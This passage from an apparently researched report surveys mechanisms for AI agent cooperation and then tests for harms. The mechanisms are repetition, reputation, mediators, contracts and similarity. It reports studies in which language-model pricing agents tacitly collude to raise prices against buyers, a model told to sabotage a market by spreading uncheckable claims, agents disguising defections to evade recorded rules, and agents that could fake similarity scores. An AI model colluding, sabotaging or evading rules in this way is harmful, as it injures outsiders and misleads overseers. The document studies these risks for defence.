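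4. Defecting therefore brings no gain if 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

A one-in-three chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation. The threat of defection is also believable, because once both agents defect, neither gains by cooperating alone. The equilibrium is therefore subgame-perfect.

The agents must not know which round is the last. If they know there will be exactly ten, they can't punish a defection in the tenth, so both defect there. Their behaviour in the ninth round then can't affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

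Grim trigger also never returns to cooperation after a defection. If each agent defects by accident in 1% of rounds, cooperation has only a 13% chance of lasting 100 rounds. Tit-for-tat lets a defector restore cooperation by cooperating again. With these payoffs, it is a Nash equilibrium at the same threshold of 1/3.

Repetition allows many other equilibria. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) mentions one in which one player always cooperates and the other does so 70% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player would average 2.1 per round and the second 3.3. The first player accepts this because it would get only 1 per round if cooperation broke down. Strategies from different equilibria usually fail to cooperate with each other, so agents from two developers can fail to cooperate even if each agent cooperates with its own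 copies.

### Reputation

In a large marketplace, an agent may never meet the same partner twice. A public record can still deter defection, because future partners can see past defections and respond. The simplest record contains first-order information, meaning what the agent did in earlier rounds.

Agents may still lack an incentive to punish defectors. Suppose all agents cooperate except with a partner that defected in its last round. An agent that meets such a partner gains 1 by defecting, but its own record then shows a defection, so its next partner will defect against it. To clear its record, it must cooperate in that round and get 0 instead of 3. If the chance of another round is above 1/3, the agent does better to cooperate with the defector and keep a clean record. But if every agent does this, nobody punishes defectors. Economists call agents that leave the punishing to others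 second-order free riders.

Higher-order information solves this by also showing whom an agent defected against, how that partner had treated others, and so on. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) describes a simple rule for using this information.

| What the agent did | Partner had a good reputation | Partner had a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Good | Bad |
| Defected | Bad | Good |

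Under this norm, an agent keeps its good reputation if it punishes a defector and loses it if it does not. An agent with a bad reputation can regain a good one with a single correct action. The norm emerged through selection and mutation in the evolutionary model.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* divides a norm for indirect reciprocity into an action rule, which specifies how agents treat others based on reputation, and an assessment rule, which updates the reputations. The best-known norms, called the leading eight, bring cooperation close to 100% when everyone adopts them. A designer who publishes only a history of past actions provides neither rule and relies on the agents to interpret the history in the same way.

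### Recommendations

A designer may also be able to advise agents but not compel them. Suppose the designer draws a combination of actions at random from a distribution that everyone knows, and privately tells each agent only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

In the game of chicken, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The designer could pick one of the three outcomes other than mutual defection, each with probability 1/3.

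- An agent told to defect knows that its partner was told to cooperate. It gets 4 by obeying and 3 by disobeying.
- An agent told to cooperate knows that its partner is equally likely to have been told either action. It gets (3 + 1)/2 = 2 by obeying and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 by disobeying, so it has nothing to gain.

| Outcome in chicken | Expected total welfare | Expected reward of each agent |
|---|---|---|
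| Pure equilibrium: one agent always gives way | 5 | 1 and 4 |
| Mixed equilibrium: each cooperates half the time | 4 | 2 and 2 |
| Private recommendations | 16/3, or about 5.33 | 2.67 and 2.67 |

No correlated equilibrium of this game has higher welfare. If the designer recommended mutual cooperation any more often, an agent told to cooperate would think its partner more likely to cooperate than to defect, and would gain by defecting. Each recommendation must also stay private, because an agent that knew both agents had been told to cooperate would defect.

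Recommendations can split agents up. In the earlier experiment with two identical roads, every language model received the same message and most made the same choice. If each agent instead received its own recommendation, with half sent to each road, none could shorten its trip by disobeying. Recommendations can also share an advantage between agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, describe two companies whose agents must use the same communication format. One format gives the first company 5 and the second 3, the other reverses these payoffs, and each company loses 2 if the formats don't match. If a coin toss that both can see picks the format, each company gets 4 on average.

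Recommendations don't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent told to cooperate still raises its payoff by 1 by defecting, whatever its partner was told. For this reason, Tewolde and colleagues exclude recommendations, along with unenforced promises, from their comparison of mechanisms.

The advice may have more effect if the agents play repeatedly. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) study agents that take advice from a few shared language models and don't know which model advised their opponents. They prove that, under repeated play, any achievable outcome that gives every agent at least what it could secure alone can be reached arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. These outcomes include good and bad ones, so sharing an adviser doesn't guarantee either kind.

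### Mediators

A mediator acts for the agents that choose to delegate to it, and the other agents act for themselves. The mediator announces in advance what it will do for each possible set of delegating agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can promise to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone.

| With the mediator | Other delegates | Other cooperates directly | Other defects directly |
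|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperate directly | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect directly | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating never earns an agent less than defecting, and it earns 3 instead of 1 if the partner also delegates. The agent has to trust the mediator but not its partner. If the partner delegates with probability *z*, delegating earns 2*z* more than defecting on average, so even a naive learner will learn to delegate more often as long as its partner sometimes delegates. If the partner never delegates, both actions earn the same, and two defectors may keep defecting.

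*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) cites a proof by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz that in symmetric games, a mediator can always make it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, with the highest welfare that such an equilibrium allows. Agents need to tell the mediator only whether they are delegating. The equilibrium may still fail if several agents stop delegating together, and checking every possible group quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows.

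The all-or-nothing promise is also riskier in larger groups, because a single faulty agent can destroy the whole gain. Suppose each of five agents can give up 1 to give 3 to every other agent. If all delegate, each gets 11. If one refuses and the mediator then defects for the rest, everyone gets 0. The mediator could continue to cooperate for the other four, who would get 8 each, but the agent that refused would then get 12, more than the 11 it would get by delegating.

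*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) uses an example of agents reserving restaurants to show the harm punishment can do. If one agent refuses to delegate, a punishing mediator sends all the delegating agents to the restaurant that agent chose, which makes the evening worse for everyone. The Pareto mediator instead changes the delegating agents' choices only in ways that leave none of them worse off. This gives it less power to punish but makes delegating less risky when some agents don't take part.

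### One theorem for four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if a one-shot game has a combination of actions that every agent strictly prefers to a particular Nash equilibrium, then a subgame-perfect equilibrium with that combination's payoffs exists under each of four mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. Repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of another round, and reputation also requires higher-order information.

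The proof resembles grim trigger. The agents follow a plan that leads to the better outcome, and return to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. With a mediator, they propose the all-or-nothing promise, vote for it and delegate. With a contract, they propose and accept large payments to any agent that plays its part. If reputation includes only first-order information, cooperation can still be a Nash equilibrium, but it may depend on punishments that agents would not want to carry out.

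The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. If every agent expects the others to defect, refuse to delegate or reject the contract, none gains by behaving differently, so mutual defection remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium under all four mechanisms. The theorem's guarantee is weaker than the earlier one for contracts with a single proposer, where every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises welfare. Whether agents reach the good equilibrium has to be tested.

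### How language models used them

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues kept the games and models the same and changed only the mechanism. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every combination of models played each game three times, making over 50,000 decisions in total. They prompted each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral names.

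There were three games besides the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows by half and is split equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose a price from 2 to 5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

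Under repetition and reputation, the models saw the last three rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, which is high enough for cooperation in all four games. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the group chose one by approval voting. The table rescales rewards so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
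|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, higher-order | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | Not tested |
| Reputation, first-order | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

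Contracts have the highest average mainly because of the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma they did only slightly better than mediators, and in the trust game repetition did best. Repetition probably works poorly in the public goods game because an agent that stops contributing to punish a free rider also hurts everyone else.

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt as a check, and the order was almost reversed. Out of a possible 5 points, models averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators, 4.79 with repetition and about 4.9 with either kind of reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen gained little from contracts there. So when agents are stuck in a bad equilibrium and their incentives don't conflict, a record of past behaviour may be enough, and a contract may only add complexity.

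With contracts, individual models' scores ranged from 0.45 for GPT-4o to 1.14 for Gemini without reasoning. A score above 1 means that a model earned more, through payments or by exploiting others, than it would have if everyone had simply cooperated.

### Why the scores differ

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand than reputation. A contract states how the payoffs change, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to interpret a history, predict what its partner will do and decide how to respond. Extra history may only make this harder, which would explain why higher-order information lowered scores even though the theory requires it.

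The models' behaviour fits this account. Under reputation, 58% of their explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players, more than under any other mechanism. They defected in 80% to 100% of cases against a partner that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record yet. Most models other than Gemini also began by defecting at least half the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so many records were bad from the start.

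Mediators and contracts also benefited from the vote, because a group needed only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. At least one proposal usually had unanimous approval. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, which accounts for much of the gap between mediators and contracts.

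The last column of the table shows a simulation in which users switch to the models that earn the most. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of all six models and repeatedly increased the share of those with above-average rewards. Without a mechanism, this removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it removed models that used the mechanism badly, and cooperation became almost universal. The models did not learn during this process, so agents that keep training on their own rewards might behave differently.

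CoopEval compared one version of each mechanism, or two for reputation, so a different design could change the ranking. Tewolde points out that the reputation systems gave agents no way to agree on a norm, and that the success of mediators and contracts may depend on the voting procedure.

### Results in markets and banks

The ranking did change in a more complicated setting. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents over 200 rounds. Each agent produces one good but benefits only from consuming two others, and it can take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Programs that always cheat joined in three waves, until they made up almost half the market.

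| Mechanism | Average total reward of an honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediator | 1,556 |
| Choice of trading partners | 1,352 |
| Automatic fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

Contracts did worse than messages alone because they discouraged trade. There were 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 8,330 with the mediator and 12,563 with messages only. Signing took several steps, and a breach penalty of 6 made honest agents wary. Agents still broke 21% of the contracts that came due. The mediator was free, took one step to use, and made cheating impossible when both sides delegated.

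Reputation scores could add little because all the agents already remembered how each partner had treated them, so even the messages-only market had repetition. Each result also comes from a single run. When Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with a language model told to sabotage the market, the honest agents' rewards rose by 14%. They suggest that the saboteurs brought in extra trade, but the rise may also be chance. It is larger than the gap between contracts and messages alone, so that gap may be chance too. The mediator's lead of 29% is somewhat more convincing. The most damaging saboteurs lowered rewards by 13%, partly by spreading claims about other agents' motives that nobody could check.

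Commitments can also prevent a panic. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had seven models play depositors who can withdraw from a bank that is sound as long as most of them stay. This resembles a stag hunt, since a depositor mainly needs assurance that the others will stay. The bank failed in 77% of runs without a mechanism, and in 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing. In a similar game about renewing loans, an agreement organised by the borrower worked better than a coalition of lenders.

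Paying depositors or lenders to commit was less effective, and about half as many agents joined early. But the paid commitments allowed no early exit while the unpaid ones did, so the payment may not have caused the difference. In all versions, the successful groups were those in which many agents committed before withdrawals began to trigger further withdrawals.

### Cooperating with similar agents

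Many AI agents run on the same model, which offers another basis for cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues let two developers each submit a policy for the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. Each policy receives a noisy measure of how much the two policies differ, and cooperates if that measure is at or below its own threshold. The measure is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1.

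If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one developer lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so its agent cooperates with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.9. By the earlier formula, 1 − *x* + 3*y*, the first agent gets 1 − 0.8 + 2.7 = 2.9, less than the 3 it got before. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection. Policies that started at random usually learned to defect, while those first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies found partly cooperative equilibria.

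In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) instead gave language models a similarity score just before the models chose an action. The score was already fixed, so defecting couldn't lower it. Cooperation then makes sense only if an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. This reasoning is valid under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the evidential view to define an equilibrium in which agents take their actual similarity into account.

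Kundu and colleagues formalise the idea with a number *b*, the probability that the other agent would make the same switch. An agent that defects from mutual cooperation can expect a reward of 1 × *b* + 4 × (1 − *b*) = 4 − 3*b*, which is less than the 3 it gets by continuing to cooperate if *b* is above 1/3. Above the same threshold, an agent would also leave mutual defection, since switching to cooperation gives an expected reward of 3*b*, which is more than 1. Unlike repetition, sufficient similarity therefore leaves cooperation as the only equilibrium of this kind in the prisoner's dilemma.

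Six of the nine models tested roughly followed this pattern, although with a higher threshold than the theory requires. These six always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

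The source of the score made little difference to the models. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the prompt described the score as a measure of agreement between random coin tosses or die rolls. Models that judged their own similarity to others also tended to overestimate it. An agent could exploit this by faking a high score.

When Kundu and colleagues calculated real scores from the models' answers to moral or personality questions, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. With scores based on difficult exam questions, the models achieved 2%, because their answers differed too much. Kundu and colleagues rank the 72% result just above mediators, but they compare a result from the prisoner's dilemma alone with CoopEval's average over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, mediators reached 83% and repetition 77%, though with a different set of models.

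### Mediating the design of agents

Developers make strategic choices before their agents meet, such as which model to use and which tools to add. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that a platform should influence these choices too. They use "mediation" broadly, to include bans, payments and information as well as recommendations.

In the main example, two companies build agents to negotiate a contract. Each company can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second can also strengthen its bargaining position by adding a tool that looks up market prices.

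| Design choices | First company | Second company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Expensive models, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Equilibrium if the platform bans the tool: cheap models | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

The companies' own choices lead to the first row, although both would prefer the second. Banning the tool leads to the third row, which has the highest total. The second company then ends up with 0.05 less than before, so it would oppose the ban unless the first company shared a little of its 0.72 gain.

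The payoffs are invented, so the example shows only that such a failure is possible. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge the objections that bans can stifle useful innovation and that markets may correct themselves. They reply that platforms need ways to tell when intervention is justified. A ban is easier to enforce when the platform supplies the tool than when developers can build their own.

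## Testing whether the remedy works and whom it harms

A mechanism that makes agents cooperate can still fail, for example by using more resources than the cooperation is worth or by leaving cooperative agents open to exploitation. A designer can run the following checks in order.

| Check | Failure it catches | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mechanism's cost from welfare | Cooperation that costs too much | Cooperation rises while net welfare falls |
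| Add selfish, stronger and weaker agents | Exploitation | The average barely changes, but some agents lose a lot |
| Look for actions the rule doesn't cover | Evasion | Recorded violations fall, but welfare doesn't rise |
| Change the payoffs, group size and wording | A result that depends on the test conditions | A small change makes cooperation collapse |
| Count the people outside the group | Collusion | The agents gain and outsiders lose |

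### Welfare after costs

Researchers often judge a mechanism by how much cooperation it produces. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) shows that rewards and punishments can raise cooperation while lowering welfare. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) work out when the goals of cooperation and welfare diverge. In their model, an institution spends θ on each cooperator, who receives *a*θ. If *a* is 0.8, a fifth of the money is lost. Agents tend to copy others who earn more, and β sets how strong this tendency is.

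The prisoner's dilemma fits this model, because cooperating always costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3. With *N* agents, the long-run cooperation rate is

1 / (1 + e^(−*k*)), where *k* = β(*N* − 1) × (*a*θ − 1 − 3/(*N* − 1))

Each agent earns 2 more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and each reward wastes (1 − *a*)θ. The average net gain per agent is therefore the cooperation rate times [2 − (1 − *a*)θ]. The results below are for 100 agents with *a* = 0.8 and β = 0.1.

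| Reward per cooperator | Cooperation rate | Spending per agent | Net gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.57 | 90% | 1.41 | 1.52 |
| 1.81 | 98% | 1.78 | **1.61** |
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 0 |

An institution seeking 90% cooperation at the lowest cost would choose a reward of 1.57, but net welfare is highest at 1.81. An institution that cares only about cooperation has no reason to stop at 1.81. At a reward of 10, everyone cooperates, yet the group is no better off than if everyone defected.

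Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, add up welfare only while the population contains both cooperators and defectors, which favours rewards that keep it mixed for longer. This partly explains their theorem that, when agents strongly tend to copy more successful agents, the best reward is either zero or close to the level at which cooperators and defectors earn the same (1.29 in this example).

Their measure is also biased against punishment because it leaves out the periods when everyone cooperates, during which punishment costs nothing. They found that the best punishment was often zero unless the benefit of cooperation was many times its cost, such as 25 times in one simulation. But in the example above, a fine large enough to deter defection would bring the long-run net gain close to 2.

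In simulations, *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) found that the cheapest reward for sustaining cooperation could differ from the one that maximised welfare. Each of 10,000 agents on a grid played with its four neighbours and copied whichever earned the most, while an institution rewarded cooperators that had few cooperating neighbours. In one setting, the cheapest reward that kept cooperation above 90% was about 2.6, while welfare was highest at about 3.0.

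The total cost also depends on how long the mechanism has to run. Switching it off, as in the earlier test of a learned planner, shows whether the agents still need it.

### Selfish, stronger and weaker agents

An agent can exploit others without lowering average welfare much. Suppose ten agents always cooperate, and each plays the prisoner's dilemma with every other agent, earning 3 per game. If a newcomer that always defects replaces one of them, it earns 4 per game and the other nine each earn an average of 2.67. The overall average falls only from 3 to 2.8, but the newcomer earns 50% more than anyone else. If users switch to the agents that earn the most, as in CoopEval's selection test, defectors will spread. The designer should record each agent's reward and compare the newcomer's reward with what it would have earned by cooperating.

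Adding an agent that always defects tests only the most obvious form of exploitation. An agent trained to maximize its own reward against frozen copies of the others may find subtler forms, such as cooperating just often enough to avoid punishment.

Mixing different models is an easier test. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared games between copies of one model with games between different models. Models made the socially best choice 6 percentage points less often in the mixed games, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

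Stronger agents can also profit from weaker ones that are still learning. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had language models compete on price with standard learning algorithms. The language models earned more because they adapted faster and undercut rivals that were still trying out high prices. This advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that could calculate what they would have earned at every other price. Giving weaker agents better information may therefore help if they lose out in a test.

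### Actions the rule doesn't cover

A rule can lead agents to replace recorded harmful actions with unrecorded ones. Suppose a designer charges 3 for each recorded defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but an agent can disguise a defection, which reduces its payoff by 0.5. Disguised defection then earns 0.5 more than cooperation, whatever the agent's partner does. If both agents disguise their defections, the records show perfect cooperation, but each agent earns only 0.5. Their total welfare is 1, compared with 2 without the charge.

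Hidden effort caused a similar problem in the earlier contract experiments. To find such gaps, a designer can instruct or train an agent to earn as much as possible without triggering the rule, then compare the agents' actual rewards with the records.

The evasion may not look like the behaviour the rule targets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites an experiment in which two language models each sold the same two products. Without communicating, each withdrew from the product the other could make more cheaply. A rule that covered only messages between sellers or matching prices would have missed this.

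### Different payoffs, group sizes and wording

In the earlier public goods game, a contract that charged 0.75 for failing to invest would pass a test with four agents and fail with eight, because larger groups need a larger charge. Payoffs can also change once the system is in use, so the designer should find out how much each one can change before cooperation breaks down.

Language models add another source of variation because they may respond to a game's description as well as its payoffs. GT-HarmBench tests this with 1,535 realistic scenarios. Cobben and colleagues started with 1,612 entries in a public list of AI risks and had GPT-5.1 select those in which several parties' choices affect one another. The model then turned these into games with two players and two actions, and filtered out unrealistic or incorrect ones. In one prisoner's dilemma, two rival states each decide whether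 to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them faster.

Fifteen models played against copies of themselves and made the choices that maximised total welfare 61% of the time.

| Game | Scenarios | Socially best choices |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination: both gain by choosing the same option | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes: the same, but each prefers a different option | 141 | 47% |
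| No conflict | 28 | 100% |

Overall scores ranged from 33% for Qwen3 30B to 87% for Claude 4.5 Opus. All the models are older than today's leading ones, so the effects of wording may be more informative than the scores. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the rate of socially best choices in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by 10.6 points on average. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and gave only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. In the coordination game, shuffling the order of the options lowered success by 10.5 points, which suggests that some models had been matching each other by picking the first option.

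Cobben and colleagues then added descriptions of five mechanisms to the prompts of six models. All five raised the rate of socially best choices from its starting level of 62%, by between 3 points for contracts and 31 points for private recommendations from a trusted third party. (They call this third party a mediator, but it advises the agents instead of acting for them.)

This ranking differs from CoopEval's, where contracts did best. One likely reason is that the prompts in GT-HarmBench only described the mechanisms, while CoopEval let the models propose and vote on contracts that changed their payoffs. Recommendations leave defection as the dominant strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, so any improvement there shows that the models tend to follow advice. Agents that train on their own rewards may learn to ignore it.

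In chicken, contracts raised the share of games ending in a mutual crash, the worst outcome, from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. When models read in the prompt that the other side would swerve, they often drove straight. An assurance that helps in a stag hunt can therefore do harm in chicken. Designers need to know which game the agents are playing before they choose a mechanism, and they should also test the mechanism on similar games.

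Another useful test is to leave agents uninformed of the payoffs, so that they have to infer the effects of their actions from what happens. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues did this in a shared-resource simulation in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. They varied whether the resource was plentiful or scarce and whether the agents started out selfish or altruistic. They scored each group on how long it survived and how close its harvest came to the best sustainable level, so a group that survived by taking almost nothing would not score well on the second measure.

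### People outside the group

Cooperation among sellers can harm buyers. Lee simulates a market with four sellers whose products are similar but not identical and cost 1 to make. The following table compares the competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, with the price that maximises the sellers' combined profit. Buyers' gains come from the standard formula for this type of demand.

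| Per potential buyer, each round | Competitive price (1.33) | Monopoly price (2.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' total profit | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Buyers' total gain | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| Everyone | 1.35 | 1.16 |

Moving to the monopoly price raises sellers' welfare by 0.48 but lowers buyers' welfare by 0.66, so a designer who measured only the sellers' rewards would count the change as a success.

The sellers face a social dilemma. If one cuts its price to 1.50 while the others charge 2.05, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and each rival's falls to 0.08. If the rivals respond by charging the competitive price, the first seller's profit drops to about 0.08 per round, 0.12 less than before the cut. Two such rounds cost it more than the 0.14 it gained. Repetition can therefore sustain high prices just as it sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and a binding contract between the sellers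 would do so more directly.

### How pricing algorithms learn to collude

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that simple learning programs can learn to collude on their own. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning to estimate how much profit each price would bring over time, given recent prices. The sellers tried many prices at first. When a price cut led the rival to cut its price too, the estimated value of cutting fell. The sellers settled above the competitive price without exchanging messages, and they punished price cuts before returning to the high price.

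Lee describes a dispute over whether this is real coordination. Some researchers showed that prices can also stay high because the programs stop exploring too early. Others found that prices can become competitive if the programs also learn from what other prices would have earned. Q-learning needs long training, and competitors can exploit it. However, Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices.

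Language models don't need this training to set high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents could not communicate and were told to maximise long-run profit. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. They rose further when the prompt included an instruction to avoid actions that undermine profitability than when it included a statement that lower prices usually increase sales.

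To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the games and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price, so fear of retaliation was at least part of the cause. The main results also held with GPT-5.2.

### How robust the collusion is

Later experiments show that language models can keep prices high, but their results differ on how easily. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that the prompt's wording had the same effect, but prices were lower. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% for the second.

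In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the sellers one feature at a time, mostly using versions of DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
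| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Differences in patience or data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Collusion also weakened as the number of sellers grew.

Lee found less reassuring results in markets of four sellers running the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none because its prices drifted above the monopoly level, which is even worse for buyers. A designer who looked only at profits could mistake this result for competition.

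Mixing models from different companies did not reliably lower prices. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to lead prices upwards but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took some of its customers. The seller that raises prices may therefore not profit the most, which matters for deciding who is liable.

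The way a seller uses the model may explain some of the disagreement. Bichler and colleagues studied a more competitive market, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Most pairs of standard learning algorithms ended up near the competitive price. Language models that saw the full price history and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Those that saw a summary of their own profits and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they played each other. These differences make any general estimate of the risk unreliable, so a designer should test the exact models, prompts and information that the sellers will use.

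The same experiments suggest some remedies. Garra found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not eliminate the problem. Charging sellers the damages they could expect to pay if caught brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a seller that set prices at random lowered them further. Limiting what sellers can see of each other's prices may also help, because a public record that supports useful cooperation in one market can support collusion in another.

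### Evidence from real markets

Language models already set some real prices. Keppo and colleagues mention Project Vend, in which Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small shop, and Delta Air Lines, which uses generative AI for some domestic fares. Fish and colleagues add Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. But early in 2026, Keppo and colleagues considered such uses too recent to have produced large-scale public data, so nearly all the evidence on collusion between language models comes from simulations.

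Field evidence is better for older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted such software, but not when only one did. The US government has sued RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the Department of Justice reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and that a court allowed several states to continue their own case against RealPage and three landlords.

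### Publishing the results

Tewolde proposes that designers publish a mechanism card, like the model cards AI companies release with their models. It would list what the mechanism requires, its formal guarantees, the exact version tested, how well it performed and any safety failures. For the earlier contract under which a defector pays a cooperator 1.5, the requirements would include a reliable record of both agents' actions and a way to collect the payment. The guarantee would be that cooperation is dominant as long as an agent gains less than 1.5 by defecting.

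The card would also need to identify who was affected. Tewolde lists the exploitation of weaker agents and collusion against third parties among the questions still under study. CoopEval's scores don't measure harm to outsiders, so a high score isn't enough to show that a mechanism is safe to use in a market.
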